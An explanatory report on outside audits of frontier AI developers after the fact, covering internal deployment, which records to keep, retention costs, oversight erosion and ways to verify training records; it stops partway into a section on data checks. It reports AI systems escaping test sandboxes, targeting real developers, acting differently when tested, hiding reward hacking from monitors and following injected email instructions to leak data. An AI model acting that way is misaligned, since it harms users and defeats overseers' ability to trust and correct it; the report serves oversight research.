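# Auditing frontier AI developers after the fact: records, access, legal powers and capacity

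## What a retrospective audit is and why developers' unpublished work calls for one

A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) company is an outside review of training or deployment that has already happened. The auditor uses evidence the public cannot see, such as internal logs and interviews with staff, to try to establish which models the company trained, how it used them and whether its own account is true. This report is about audits of frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the time.

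A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. During a training run, the developer's computers process data and adjust the weights step by step so that the model's outputs improve on some measure. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. Early training mostly teaches the model to predict text. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the computers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model often attempts these tasks as an AI agent, which means it works through many steps with some independence, running code or operating other software. The stored record of one agent's run is called a transcript. It contains the inputs, outputs and actions, and sometimes the chain of thought, which is the text a model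 writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Training can produce a large number of transcripts, and so can everyday use of the model by the developer's staff.

That everyday use is called internal deployment, and definitions of it differ. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes a publicly released model that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Auditors need the wider definition because they can learn little from a model's public release about what the version on the company's own machines can do or has been doing.

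### Models at work before, or without, a public release

Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April and released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. As Delaney and colleagues recount, Anthropic did not plan to sell the model generally because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. So for six weeks, a model that Anthropic would later judge too dangerous for general release was available inside the company. Outsiders know when this period began because Anthropic published the date in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's properties and risks.

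The same system card discloses that Anthropic kept "helpful-only" snapshots of Mythos Preview, which lack the usual safeguards. It gave one to participants in a trial of virology work and compared them with people who had an older model or no AI help. This is sensible testing, since testers learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer. But the variant with the greatest potential for misuse existed only inside the company and its trials, where the public was never going to see it used.

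Neither case is new to 2026. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, and finished its speech model Voice Engine in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the internal-only period has shortened since then. Their evidence is thin, though, because the three weeks they give for GPT-5 is how long the evaluation organisation METR had access before release, and they concede that OpenAI may have been testing the model for longer.

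A model's access during that period probably matters more than the period's length. Internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights. Stix and colleagues distinguish between permission to read (the company's code and research, for instance), to write (the code that will train the next model) and to execute (for example, adding that code to the company's codebase without waiting for an engineer). Delaney and colleagues worry that a misbehaving model or a malicious employee could use this access to sabotage the training of later models, such as by poisoning their synthetic training data or corrupting the AI systems that grade them. Such damage could be hard to detect and could compound from one generation of models to the next.

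*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that an external audit after deployment can delay the remedy and let harmful effects spread in the meantime. This is a real drawback for faulty products, and a good reason to keep testing them before release. It is a weaker objection to auditing internal models retrospectively because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out, internal deployment lies upstream of everything the public later receives. A fault in one model may carry over into the data or code of a later one, and an auditor who finds it late can still stop it there.

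Competition could widen the gap. A model that speeds up AI research is very valuable to its developer, and selling access would give rivals the same advantage. Stix and colleagues therefore expect developers to keep a growing number of their most capable systems internal, some for as long as they are in use. They based this forecast on incentives, and the case of Mythos Preview does not confirm it, because Anthropic's stated reason for holding that model back was the risk of cyberattacks.

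Their main finding, in April 2025, was that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent". They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be read to cover more than a public release, and some definitions expressly included internal use, so part of the legal language needed to govern internal deployment already existed. They present their claims about what happens inside companies as conjecture. They argue that safeguards often reduce a model's capability and that a company has weaker commercial reasons to make a product safe when it has no customers for it, and they infer that internal safeguards might be looser. They also acknowledge that there was no public evidence about what internal systems had permission to do. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the safeguards were poor, which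 is reason enough for an audit.

As of 2026, California, New York and the European Union have frameworks under which developers report on risks from internal use of their AI systems. However, the developers write these reports themselves and, as Delaney and colleagues observe, have considerable discretion over what goes in. To narrow that discretion, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what a developer should disclose about an internal model's capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Fuller reports would help, but readers would still be unable to check them. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or how companies use them, and oversight depends on information that only oversight could compel. Giving an outside auditor access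 to the company's records is one way to get that information.

### How it differs from other reviews

"Retrospective audit" does not appear to be an established term in writing on AI. This report uses it to mean a review of work already done, carried out by someone outside the developer using evidence that is not public. General definitions of auditing allow for this. Verma and colleagues, for example, quote one in which the auditor assesses an entity's "past or present behavior" against predefined standards.

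The closest named idea is the third-party training run assessment, which a post on the forum LessWrong, *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, recommends. The post focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend. Understanding how scheming emerges in training takes expertise that people who build models may not have, and outside evaluators could pool that expertise and apply it across several developers. Such an assessment is narrower than a retrospective audit because it covers the training run but not what the company did with the model afterwards. An older typology, Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, separates evaluations of AI systems from audits of training design, deployment and security. It classifies audits by what the auditor inspects, so audits in any of its categories could be retrospective.

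| Review | Who does it | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | The developer's staff or outside testers | Shortly before public release | The finished model's behaviour in tests |
| Live monitoring | Usually the developer, largely with automated tools | While the model runs | Current activity and the alerts it sets off |
| Internal audit | The developer's own auditors, or a firm that it hires for the role | On a schedule, ad hoc or continuously | Company records, systems and staff |
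| Retrospective audit | Someone outside the developer | After the training or use under review | Non-public transcripts, logs, documents and interviews, and sometimes tests of saved checkpoints |

Pre-deployment evaluation can stop a release, which is a large advantage over retrospective evaluation. But a model that never goes on sale may never trigger such an evaluation, and a good result on the finished model reveals little about what earlier checkpoints did or how agents behaved during training.

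Live monitoring can interrupt a harmful action, which a later review cannot do. But it mostly catches what somebody thought to look for, while a later auditor can search the same logs with a new question. In practice, the two overlap. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could watch current work and also read last month's transcripts.

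Internal audit is the type of audit most easily confused with a retrospective audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists subjects that an outside auditor would also want to cover, from dangerous capabilities to access controls and board oversight, and one of its options is to outsource the whole function. Both types can therefore cover the same subjects and use external auditors, but they differ in who commissions the work and who learns the result. Companies rarely share internal audit findings with outsiders, according to Verma and colleagues, and outsiders do not regard such audits as independent.

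Retrospective audits come in two forms. In a periodic review, auditors check at intervals whether the whole company's safety claims and practices have held up across its models, security and decision-making. In an investigation after an incident, they work backwards from a known event through transcripts, permissions and decisions to find out what happened and why. An investigation addresses a more specific question but can begin only once somebody has noticed that something went wrong, whereas a periodic review can find problems that nobody noticed if the auditor samples in the right places.

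### How much confidence an audit can give

A January 2026 proposal gives the most developed account of what such an auditor should do. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work, with deep and secure access to non-public information, to verify whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. This definition is broader than retrospective auditing because it includes tests of new models and continuous monitoring. The proposal treats the company as the main unit of analysis. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, customer variants and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, so even an accurate audit of the flagship model can lead to wrong conclusions about the company.

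The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4. The level reflects how much confidence in the findings the auditor's access and effort justify, so a company with terrible safety practices could receive a bad report at a high AAL.

AAL-1 gives limited assurance. Over a few weeks, or at most a few months, the auditor works mainly with black-box access, sending inputs to a system and studying its outputs. The auditor may also get some additional access, such as the chain of thought, several checkpoints and the ability to switch off safety filters. The company supplies an organisation chart, written statements and a limited set of internal documents. The auditor can then find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out and obvious mismatches between a policy and its documentation, but takes the company's word for most other things. The proposal counts METR's review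 of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

An AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit takes months at least and relies mainly on direct evidence, including samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, information on past incidents and interviews across several departments. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own evaluations and confirms that the audited model is the one in use. An audit at this level should uncover negligence and cherry-picked test results, but may well miss sophisticated fraud, because it still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

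At AAL-3, high assurance, the engagement runs for years and the auditor may examine any system or decision. The auditor has white-box access, including to the model's weights and internal activity. This level also adds compute accounting, in which the auditor reconciles the company's computing capacity with its declared uses. A large training run needs a lot of chip time, so if every substantial block of the company's chip time has a verified purpose, the company cannot have hidden a major run. Someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

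AAL-4 is for readers who believe the company will cheat whenever it can. It requires tamper-evident logs, hardware that cryptographically proves its own configuration, unannounced inspections and several audit teams with no shared dependencies. The proposal describes this level as "treaty-grade", meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

By very rough estimates, an engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. In January 2026 the proposal described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, but said they might become possible in early and late 2027 respectively if serious investment began soon. It therefore recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

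These recommendations look reasonable given what was feasible, but they do not address the question, raised by cases like Mythos Preview, of whether there are other such models that outsiders have not heard about. The proposal itself lists undisclosed training runs among the things that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 cannot detect. An auditor at those levels can test a developer's account of the work it has disclosed, but will usually have to trust that the developer has left nothing out.

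## The records an audit needs and how long they must be kept

An auditor can test a developer's account of events only against records made at the time and not since deleted. Engineers keep some of these records because their work depends on them. Others, such as a log of which employee used which unreleased model, exist only if the company decided in advance to keep them. The table sorts the main records by the question each helps to answer. An auditor would have to check separately that the records are genuine.

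| Area | Record | Question it helps to answer | What the auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Code versions and run settings | How did the developer train the model? | Whether the method or safeguard it describes was in the code that ran |
| Training | Lists of datasets | What did the model learn from? | Whether training included hazardous material, user data or the answers to later tests |
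| Training | Reinforcement-learning environments and reward rules | Which behaviour did training reward? | Whether the developer rewarded a bad behaviour by accident |
| Training | Checkpoints | When did an ability or behaviour first appear? | How earlier versions would have done on tests that nobody ran at the time |
| Training | Compute logs | How many runs were there, and how large? | Whether a run is missing from the developer's account |
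| Training | Evaluation results, including repeats and failures | What did the developer know, and when? | Whether the published scores were typical or hand-picked |
| Deployment | Transcripts with chain of thought | What did the agent do, and what did it write before doing it? | Whether a harmful act looks like a mistake, an instruction or a plan |
| Deployment | Tool calls and the results that came back | What did the agent change outside itself? | Whether a command reached its target |
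| Deployment | Permissions | What could the agent have done? | How much damage was possible, and where a human had to approve |
| Deployment | Usage records | Who used which model, and when? | When internal deployment began, and with which version |
| Decisions | Risk assessments and approvals | Who accepted the risk, and on what grounds? | Whether the approval came before the use |
| Decisions | Staff messages | What worried people at the time? | Whether managers heard an objection and overrode it |
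| Decisions | Interviews | What did nobody write down? | How the company works in practice, where this differs from its policies |

Most of the training and deployment records are what *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* calls "technical information". Giving an auditor access to them increases the risk of a damaging leak.

An audit needs the reward rules, which are easy to overlook. These are the code and instructions that score a model's attempts during training. Anthropic has disclosed that a technical error gave this code access to Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. A model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning worse evidence of why the model acts as it does. To tell which episodes the error affected, an auditor would need the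 version of the scoring code used in each one, because the transcripts alone would not show this.

Decision records show whether a company followed its own rules. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes a gap in the public record, which names a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit ends but no role that can withdraw that approval. Somebody inside the company may well have that power, and an auditor could find out by checking past approvals or asking staff. Interviews are often the only way to learn of an arrangement that nobody wrote down. But they are weaker evidence than written records of what people believed at the time, because staff now know how things turned out.

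### What investigators of an incident need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out in detail which deployment records help to explain which causes of an incident. It borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. Some causes are in the system: its training data, the feedback it received, its standing instructions, or the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes inputs to the model and runs its tools. Others are in the context, such as a vague task or a web page with hidden instructions. The causes closest to the harm are what the paper calls cognitive errors, in which the agent fails to notice something, misreads it, chooses badly or carries out the action incorrectly. The paper uses these terms to sort observable failures and does not claim that the model thinks as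 a person does.

Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data without the user doing anything. From public sources, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised that it came from elsewhere and complied anyway. The two faults probably need different repairs. To tell them apart, an investigator would want the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, and a history of changes to Copilot's defences before and after the patch.

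Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of information. The first is an activity log with timestamps, version numbers, and the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first. The second is documentation of the system, with a change log for each new version. After a severe incident, they also want investigators to have access to the same model in the same software environment so that they can replay what happened. The third is information about the agent's tools, such as how the agent obtained its credentials and what state a tool was in before and after it was used. The activity log may not contain all of this tool information. For example, snapshots of a browser may not show whether the user agreed to a data policy in an earlier session.

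Only three items in the activity log are relevant to all three kinds of cause: the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps. A company that could keep only part of the log should keep these, although investigators also need the complete inputs to replay the incident.

Auditors need change logs because even the developer may not know what went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become overly flattering. The company wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. An outsider without a list of those changes could hardly have formed or tested that hypothesis.

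The framework is a proposal. The EchoLeak example shows what evidence an investigator using it would request, but doesn't test how well it works with full evidence. The framework is also built around incidents, and its list omits staff messages and release approvals, which an auditor of the whole company would need.

### How long developers keep them

Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. All these terms concern customers' data, so they do not show how long a developer keeps the transcripts a retrospective audit needs most, which come from its own training runs and from agents its staff use.

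Thirty days would be too short for that purpose. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before the public knew that the model existed. If Anthropic had deleted its internal transcripts after 30 days, those from the first 12 days would have been gone before the public learned of the model.

Stored transcripts have already been used to check for earlier incidents. After Anthropic found that Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be closed simulations, it searched its stored transcripts for similar cases. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Because Anthropic ran the search with its own model, outsiders have to take the result largely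 on trust, though they could ask to repeat it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also searched its past transcripts after Claude Mythos 5 targeted real software developers during one of its tests. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages.

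OpenAI can collect such records on its internal coding agents. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen recounts that OpenAI described in March 2026 a monitor that reads the whole conversation, including chains of thought and tool outputs, within 30 minutes of a session's end. Less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic falls outside it, mainly from bespoke or local setups. That coverage is impressive, but an auditor would also need to know how long OpenAI keeps what the monitor reads. The uncovered traffic deserves attention too, since someone with something to hide would have reason to use an unusual setup.

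The law regulates reporting more than it regulates keeping the underlying evidence. California's SB 53, for example, requires quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which can still exist after the transcripts behind them are gone. In Europe, the third draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Ezell and colleagues discuss, committed developers to report the events that led to a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording alone, a developer that had deleted its logs could comply by reporting very little. The EU AI Act sets minimum retention periods for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Once those duties apply, providers must keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. A developer's in-house coding agents would not normally be classed as high-risk.

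Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation needs more time, and keep logs longer from the start when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases from users' accounts. They say many companies delete logs early because of storage costs and user privacy.

### What it would cost to keep them

Cost is a weak argument against keeping text records. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents at once, day and night. Each writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second and reads 250 tokens of new material, such as files and tool outputs, in the same time. A token is about 4 bytes, and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. These round numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular company.

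Each agent then writes 4.32 million tokens a day and reads another 21.6 million, which comes to about 104 megabytes of text. Together, the 10,000 agents produce roughly 1 terabyte a day, or 378 terabytes a year. Storing that year of text for a further year costs about $91,000. If generating text costs $10 per million tokens written, running the same agents costs $432,000 a day. Storage and running costs both grow in proportion to the number of agents, so their ratio would be the same with more agents.

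Other records are much larger. The table applies the same storage price to a model with one trillion weights, trained for 13 weeks.

| Record | Further assumption | Size | Cost of keeping it for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, reward rules, permissions and approvals | 1 terabyte in all | 1 terabyte | $240 |
| Weekly checkpoints, weights only | 2 bytes per weight | 26 terabytes | about $6,000 |
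| A year of transcripts, text only | As above | 378 terabytes | about $91,000 |
| A year of screenshots | One of 0.5 megabytes per agent every ten seconds | 16,000 terabytes | about $3.8 million |
| Hourly checkpoints from which training could resume | 14 bytes per weight | 31,000 terabytes | about $7.3 million |
| A year of internal activity | 2 megabytes per token written | 32 million terabytes | about $7.6 billion |

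Nobody would store a model's internal activity, and there is no need to, because an auditor who has the model's weights and a transcript can run the text through the model again and recompute that activity, at least closely. It is therefore worth keeping the exact weights of every version in serious use. At 2 terabytes, each version costs less than $500 a year to store, and without the weights the auditor could not do this kind of analysis at all.

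Careless logging can make even text expensive to store. At each step, an agent's software typically sends the model the entire conversation so far. The transcripts AISI scanned averaged about 100 messages. If each message added 2,000 tokens, a transcript of that length would contain 200,000 tokens, but a system that saved the full input at every step would store about 10 million, 50 times as many. Saving each message once and recording the order avoids this duplication.

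### The privacy of users

Privacy is a better reason to delete records. Customers' transcripts may contain medical questions, trade secrets or passwords, and once a company stores them, thieves, courts and curious employees may obtain them. Customers who signed up expecting their data to be deleted after 30 days could fairly object if an audit regime required companies to keep it longer. Ezell and colleagues add that companies are unsure what liability they take on by documenting incidents, which discourages them from keeping full records.

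Most of the records that a retrospective audit needs are not about customers. A developer could keep transcripts of training runs, evaluations and agents used by staff for years and still delete customers' conversations after a month. Keeping these records still raises privacy concerns, because training data can include user conversations and employees have privacy interests too. For customer data, Ezell and colleagues suggest replacing names with anonymous identifiers, publishing only redacted logs in incident reports and showing investigators fuller logs when a case merits it.

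A company that extends retention only when a monitor raises an alarm would still lose evidence of anything the monitor was not built to detect. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible where customers have zero-retention agreements, and they suggest restricting who can have these agreements. Losing some evidence to protect customers' privacy seems reasonable for a public product, but privacy would be a poor reason to delete the transcripts of a company's own agents.

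### How the records may become less informative

A complete archive helps only if an auditor can learn something from it. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines whether that will remain possible. They interviewed 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-governmental organisations and academia, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They identify more than twenty ways current oversight could degrade, and conclude that its foundations are likely to erode unless developers act. They organise the evidence into five sources: model behaviour, chain of thought, internal activity, memory, and training for honesty.

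Records of an agent's actions are the most basic source. They work well when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but less well when the harm depends on why the agent acted. In tests, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently. AISI's companion post, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes frontier models as increasingly able to do this, and the report it accompanies warns that this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. Records of real work are probably less affected than test results, so an auditor should want both.

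The chain of thought is currently the most informative source. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), today's models have to write out long series of reasoning steps because they use the text as working memory. Models that could do more in a single pass, before writing anything, would depend less on the text, and a new architecture might let them reason entirely in internal states that people cannot read. Training can also make the chain of thought less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, and report that penalising a model for reasoning about such cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls this access to models' reasoning fragile and blames commercial as well as technical pressures. Even now, the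 written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

The model's internal activity might make up for some of that loss. Developers have begun to use simple detectors called linear probes on some live products, but more advanced methods remain experimental. These methods could become harder to apply if reinforcement learning changes the concepts a model uses internally, because tools that depend on the old concepts may fail. The experts disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that people do not share, and how much that would matter.

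Memory is still easy to inspect, because current systems store their notes and communicate with each other in text. Future systems may store memories as strings of numbers or keep adjusting their weights between sessions. If the weights keep changing, a checkpoint would soon be out of date, and an auditor would need the weights from the day of the event. A developer could afford to save 2 terabytes a day for one model, but might not be able to afford it for thousands of copies that each learn separately.

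Unlike the other four, honesty training does not yet provide much that could erode. It aims to make models more forthcoming, for example by confessing to misconduct, so that their statements can be used as evidence. Many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, it could become central to oversight as chains of thought become less useful. But honesty learned in training may not carry over to real work, particularly if the model has learned to fake compliance during training.

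The report acknowledges that these forecasts are expert judgement. A rating of "likely" means a 55 to 75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI research and development is fully automated. The experts disagreed on some of the most important questions, including whether hidden reasoning will replace reasoning in text and whether watching actions will be enough to prevent harm. In a post introducing the report, Taylor gives the personal view that AI systems that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught at present. The worry is that catching them may become harder, and AISI notes that some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the properties it depends on.

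Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers measure and forecast those properties, use several methods of oversight at once and invest in new ones. They also recommend keeping the most revealing sources out of training, so that those sources remain an independent check, and keeping logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. The forecast strengthens the case for logs, because if chains of thought do become less revealing, today's transcripts may be more informative than any from later models. By the estimates above, those transcripts also cost very little to keep.

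## How auditors can check that the records are true and complete

A developer that wants to mislead an auditor can write a false record, edit a true one later, or hand over true records of only some of its work. Altered transcripts turned up in July 2026, in a case that a later section describes. Cryptography can expose later edits with little effort. To detect a record that was false from the start, an auditor has to repeat some of the computation it describes. Work that the developer left out of the records is the hardest to find, because the auditor has no record to examine and must look for traces in the company's chips, electricity use and bills.

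### Fixing records before anyone asks for them

The usual defence against later editing is a commitment, a short fingerprint of a record that the developer gives to an outsider soon after making the record. A program called a hash function computes the fingerprint by turning a file of any size into a string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that give the same string.

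The developer hashes a record on the day it makes it and sends the hash to an auditor, a regulator or a public ledger, which dates it. The developer keeps the record. An auditor who asks for the record two years later can hash it and compare the result with the dated hash. If they match, nobody has changed the record since that date. The hash reveals almost nothing about the contents, so the developer can share it without exposing trade secrets. Very short records are an exception, because an outsider could hash "approved" and "rejected" and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this.

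A company makes far too many records to lodge each one separately, but it can link them in a hash chain:

1. The developer hashes the first record.
2. It attaches that hash to the second record and hashes the two together.
3. It does the same for each new record, so that every hash depends on all the records before it.
4. At the end of the day, it lodges only the latest hash.

If someone later alters the fifth record, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controls the log could recompute the whole chain to fit the alteration, so a copy of the latest hash has to be kept outside the developer's control. The recomputed chain will not match that copy.

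A Merkle tree does a similar job for records that an auditor may want to see one at a time. The developer hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove later that a transcript was among a million records under that root, the developer reveals the transcript and about 20 hashes, and can keep the other records private.

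None of this guarantees that a record is true. A company could invent a safety test, commit to the invented results and produce matching records two years later. Early commitment does make lying harder, because the company has to invent its results before it knows what an investigator will ask, and keep them consistent with everything else it has lodged. But with daily lodging, it still has up to a day to alter each record first. A chain also covers only what staff put into it. If they keep a separate log for a project they want to hide, the chain will still pass verification.

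### Re-running pieces of a training run

Training is unusually easy to check by repetition, because the same starting weights, data and code should lead to nearly the same result. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues based a protocol on this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer logs the weights at intervals, along with the order in which it used the data. A verifier can then start from any logged set of weights, repeat the next training steps and check whether the result agrees with the next logged set.

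Jia and colleagues designed this protocol for ownership disputes and for customers who pay someone else to train a model. They assumed a cheat who wants credit for a model without paying to train it. They argued that working backwards from finished weights to a plausible history takes at least as much computation as honest training, which would make the fraud pointless. That argument offers little assurance about a frontier developer, which did train the model, has computing power to spare and may only want to hide what went into it. Later researchers also found ways to make a false history pass with less computation, because the protocol left the trainer too much freedom over the starting weights and the data.

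Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea for governments in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. His scheme has these steps:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at intervals and commits to them. It also keeps the data, code and settings.
2. An inspector later picks some segments of the run, a segment being the stretch between two successive checkpoints.
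3. For each one, the inspector loads the opening checkpoint, repeats the training on the declared data and compares the resulting weights with the closing checkpoint.
4. The inspector accepts a small difference. A large one means that the data, the code, the settings or the checkpoint was not what the developer declared.

Shavit saw that these steps test only the runs a developer admits to, and that publishing hashes of models does not rule out undisclosed models. He therefore wanted software built into the chips to save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory. An inspector who found a snapshot could demand the training history behind it. Governments would also track who owns the chips, since a developer could otherwise train on machines that no inspector visits.

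The inspector needs the developer's weights and data for the re-runs, and these are among a company's most valuable secrets. In principle, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could avoid disclosing them by showing that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but it is very slow for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Shavit's alternative, in which both sides agree on a neutral computer cluster they both trust and run the checks there.

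### How many segments an auditor has to check

Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training, so the auditor takes a sample. Suppose a share *f* of the segments is false and the auditor picks one at random. The chance of missing the falsehood is 1 − *f*. If the auditor makes *n* independent picks, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

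1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of segments are false, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment needs to check 299 segments at random. The chance of finding none in *n* checks is 0.99^*n*, which is no more than 0.05 when *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07.

| Share of segments that is false | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
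| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

To have a 95% chance of finding a falsified segment, an auditor needs to check about 3/*f* segments, where *f* is the fraction of segments falsified. For a given *f*, this number doesn't grow with the length of the run. But the method is unlikely to catch a developer that needs to falsify only one segment in a run of 100,000, because the auditor would have to check 95,000 segments to have a 95% chance of finding it.

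The formula also assumes that checking a false segment always reveals that it is false. If it does so only half the time, *f* effectively halves, and the auditor needs 598 checks instead of 299.

The cost of the checks depends on how long each segment is. The illustrative model used earlier for storage costs has one trillion weights and trains for 13 weeks, so hourly checkpoints would divide the run into 2,184 segments. If 1% of those segments were false, an auditor would have to re-run about an eighth of the training to find at least one with 95% confidence, which no auditor could afford at the frontier. Checkpoints every six minutes would reduce the share to about 1.4%, but storing them all for a year would cost about $73 million at the same storage price.

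*SciCheck* (2026) offers a way to avoid that storage cost. At the end of each epoch (one full pass through the data), the trainer puts that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A random number generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, determines which segments the verifier will check. The trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. The selection must come after the root is published because a trainer who knew it in advance could be honest in those segments alone. A large language model may pass over most of its data only once, so a frontier developer would need to make the random selection more often, perhaps daily, which the method allows.

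### Why a re-run rarely matches exactly

Re-running training usually produces slightly different weights, even when everyone is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up enormous numbers of terms, and the order can change with the type of chip, the software version and how much work the machine is doing at once. These tiny differences grow into visible ones over many training steps, which is another reason to re-run short segments from saved checkpoints.

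The auditor therefore has to decide how much difference to tolerate. A common measure compares the gap between the two endpoints with the distance the weights travelled:

error = |*W′* − *W*| ÷ ½(|*W′* − *W₀*| + |*W* − *W₀*|)

Here *W₀* is the opening checkpoint, *W* is the closing checkpoint the developer declared, *W′* is the closing checkpoint from the re-run, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. An error near zero means the two runs ended with almost the same weights.

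A loose tolerance lets a dishonest developer make small changes that pass, but tightening it produces more false accusations, which add up over many checks. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the trainer gets paid only if every sampled interval falls within a tolerance set by experiment. If honest intervals failed 1% of the time, an honest trainer would have only a 5% chance of passing 299 checks. An audit of that size needs a false-alarm rate well below 1% per interval, or a second check of any interval that fails.

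Several researchers have tried to remove the randomness that hardware introduces into training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer compute at higher precision than it needed, round the intermediate results, and record how it rounded the close cases so that a verifier could round them the same way. They reproduced training exactly across three different Nvidia chips. The largest model they tested was GPT-2, with 117 million weights.

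*Verde* (2025) extends this with a library of common operations that give identical bits on different hardware. Two parties whose results disagree can then search for the first training step where they differ, and for the single operation in that step that caused the difference. A referee needs to recompute only that operation. The full scheme requires at least two parties to perform the whole training run, which at least doubles the cost, and nobody is likely to pay for a frontier run twice. The search for the disputed operation seems more useful to auditors. If a developer objects that a failed check was due to hardware noise, reproducible arithmetic would let the two sides settle the matter quickly.

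### Checking the data

A main question for auditors is whether a model trained on hazardous material or on the answers to its later tests. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces two checks on the declared data that take much less compute than re-running segments of training.

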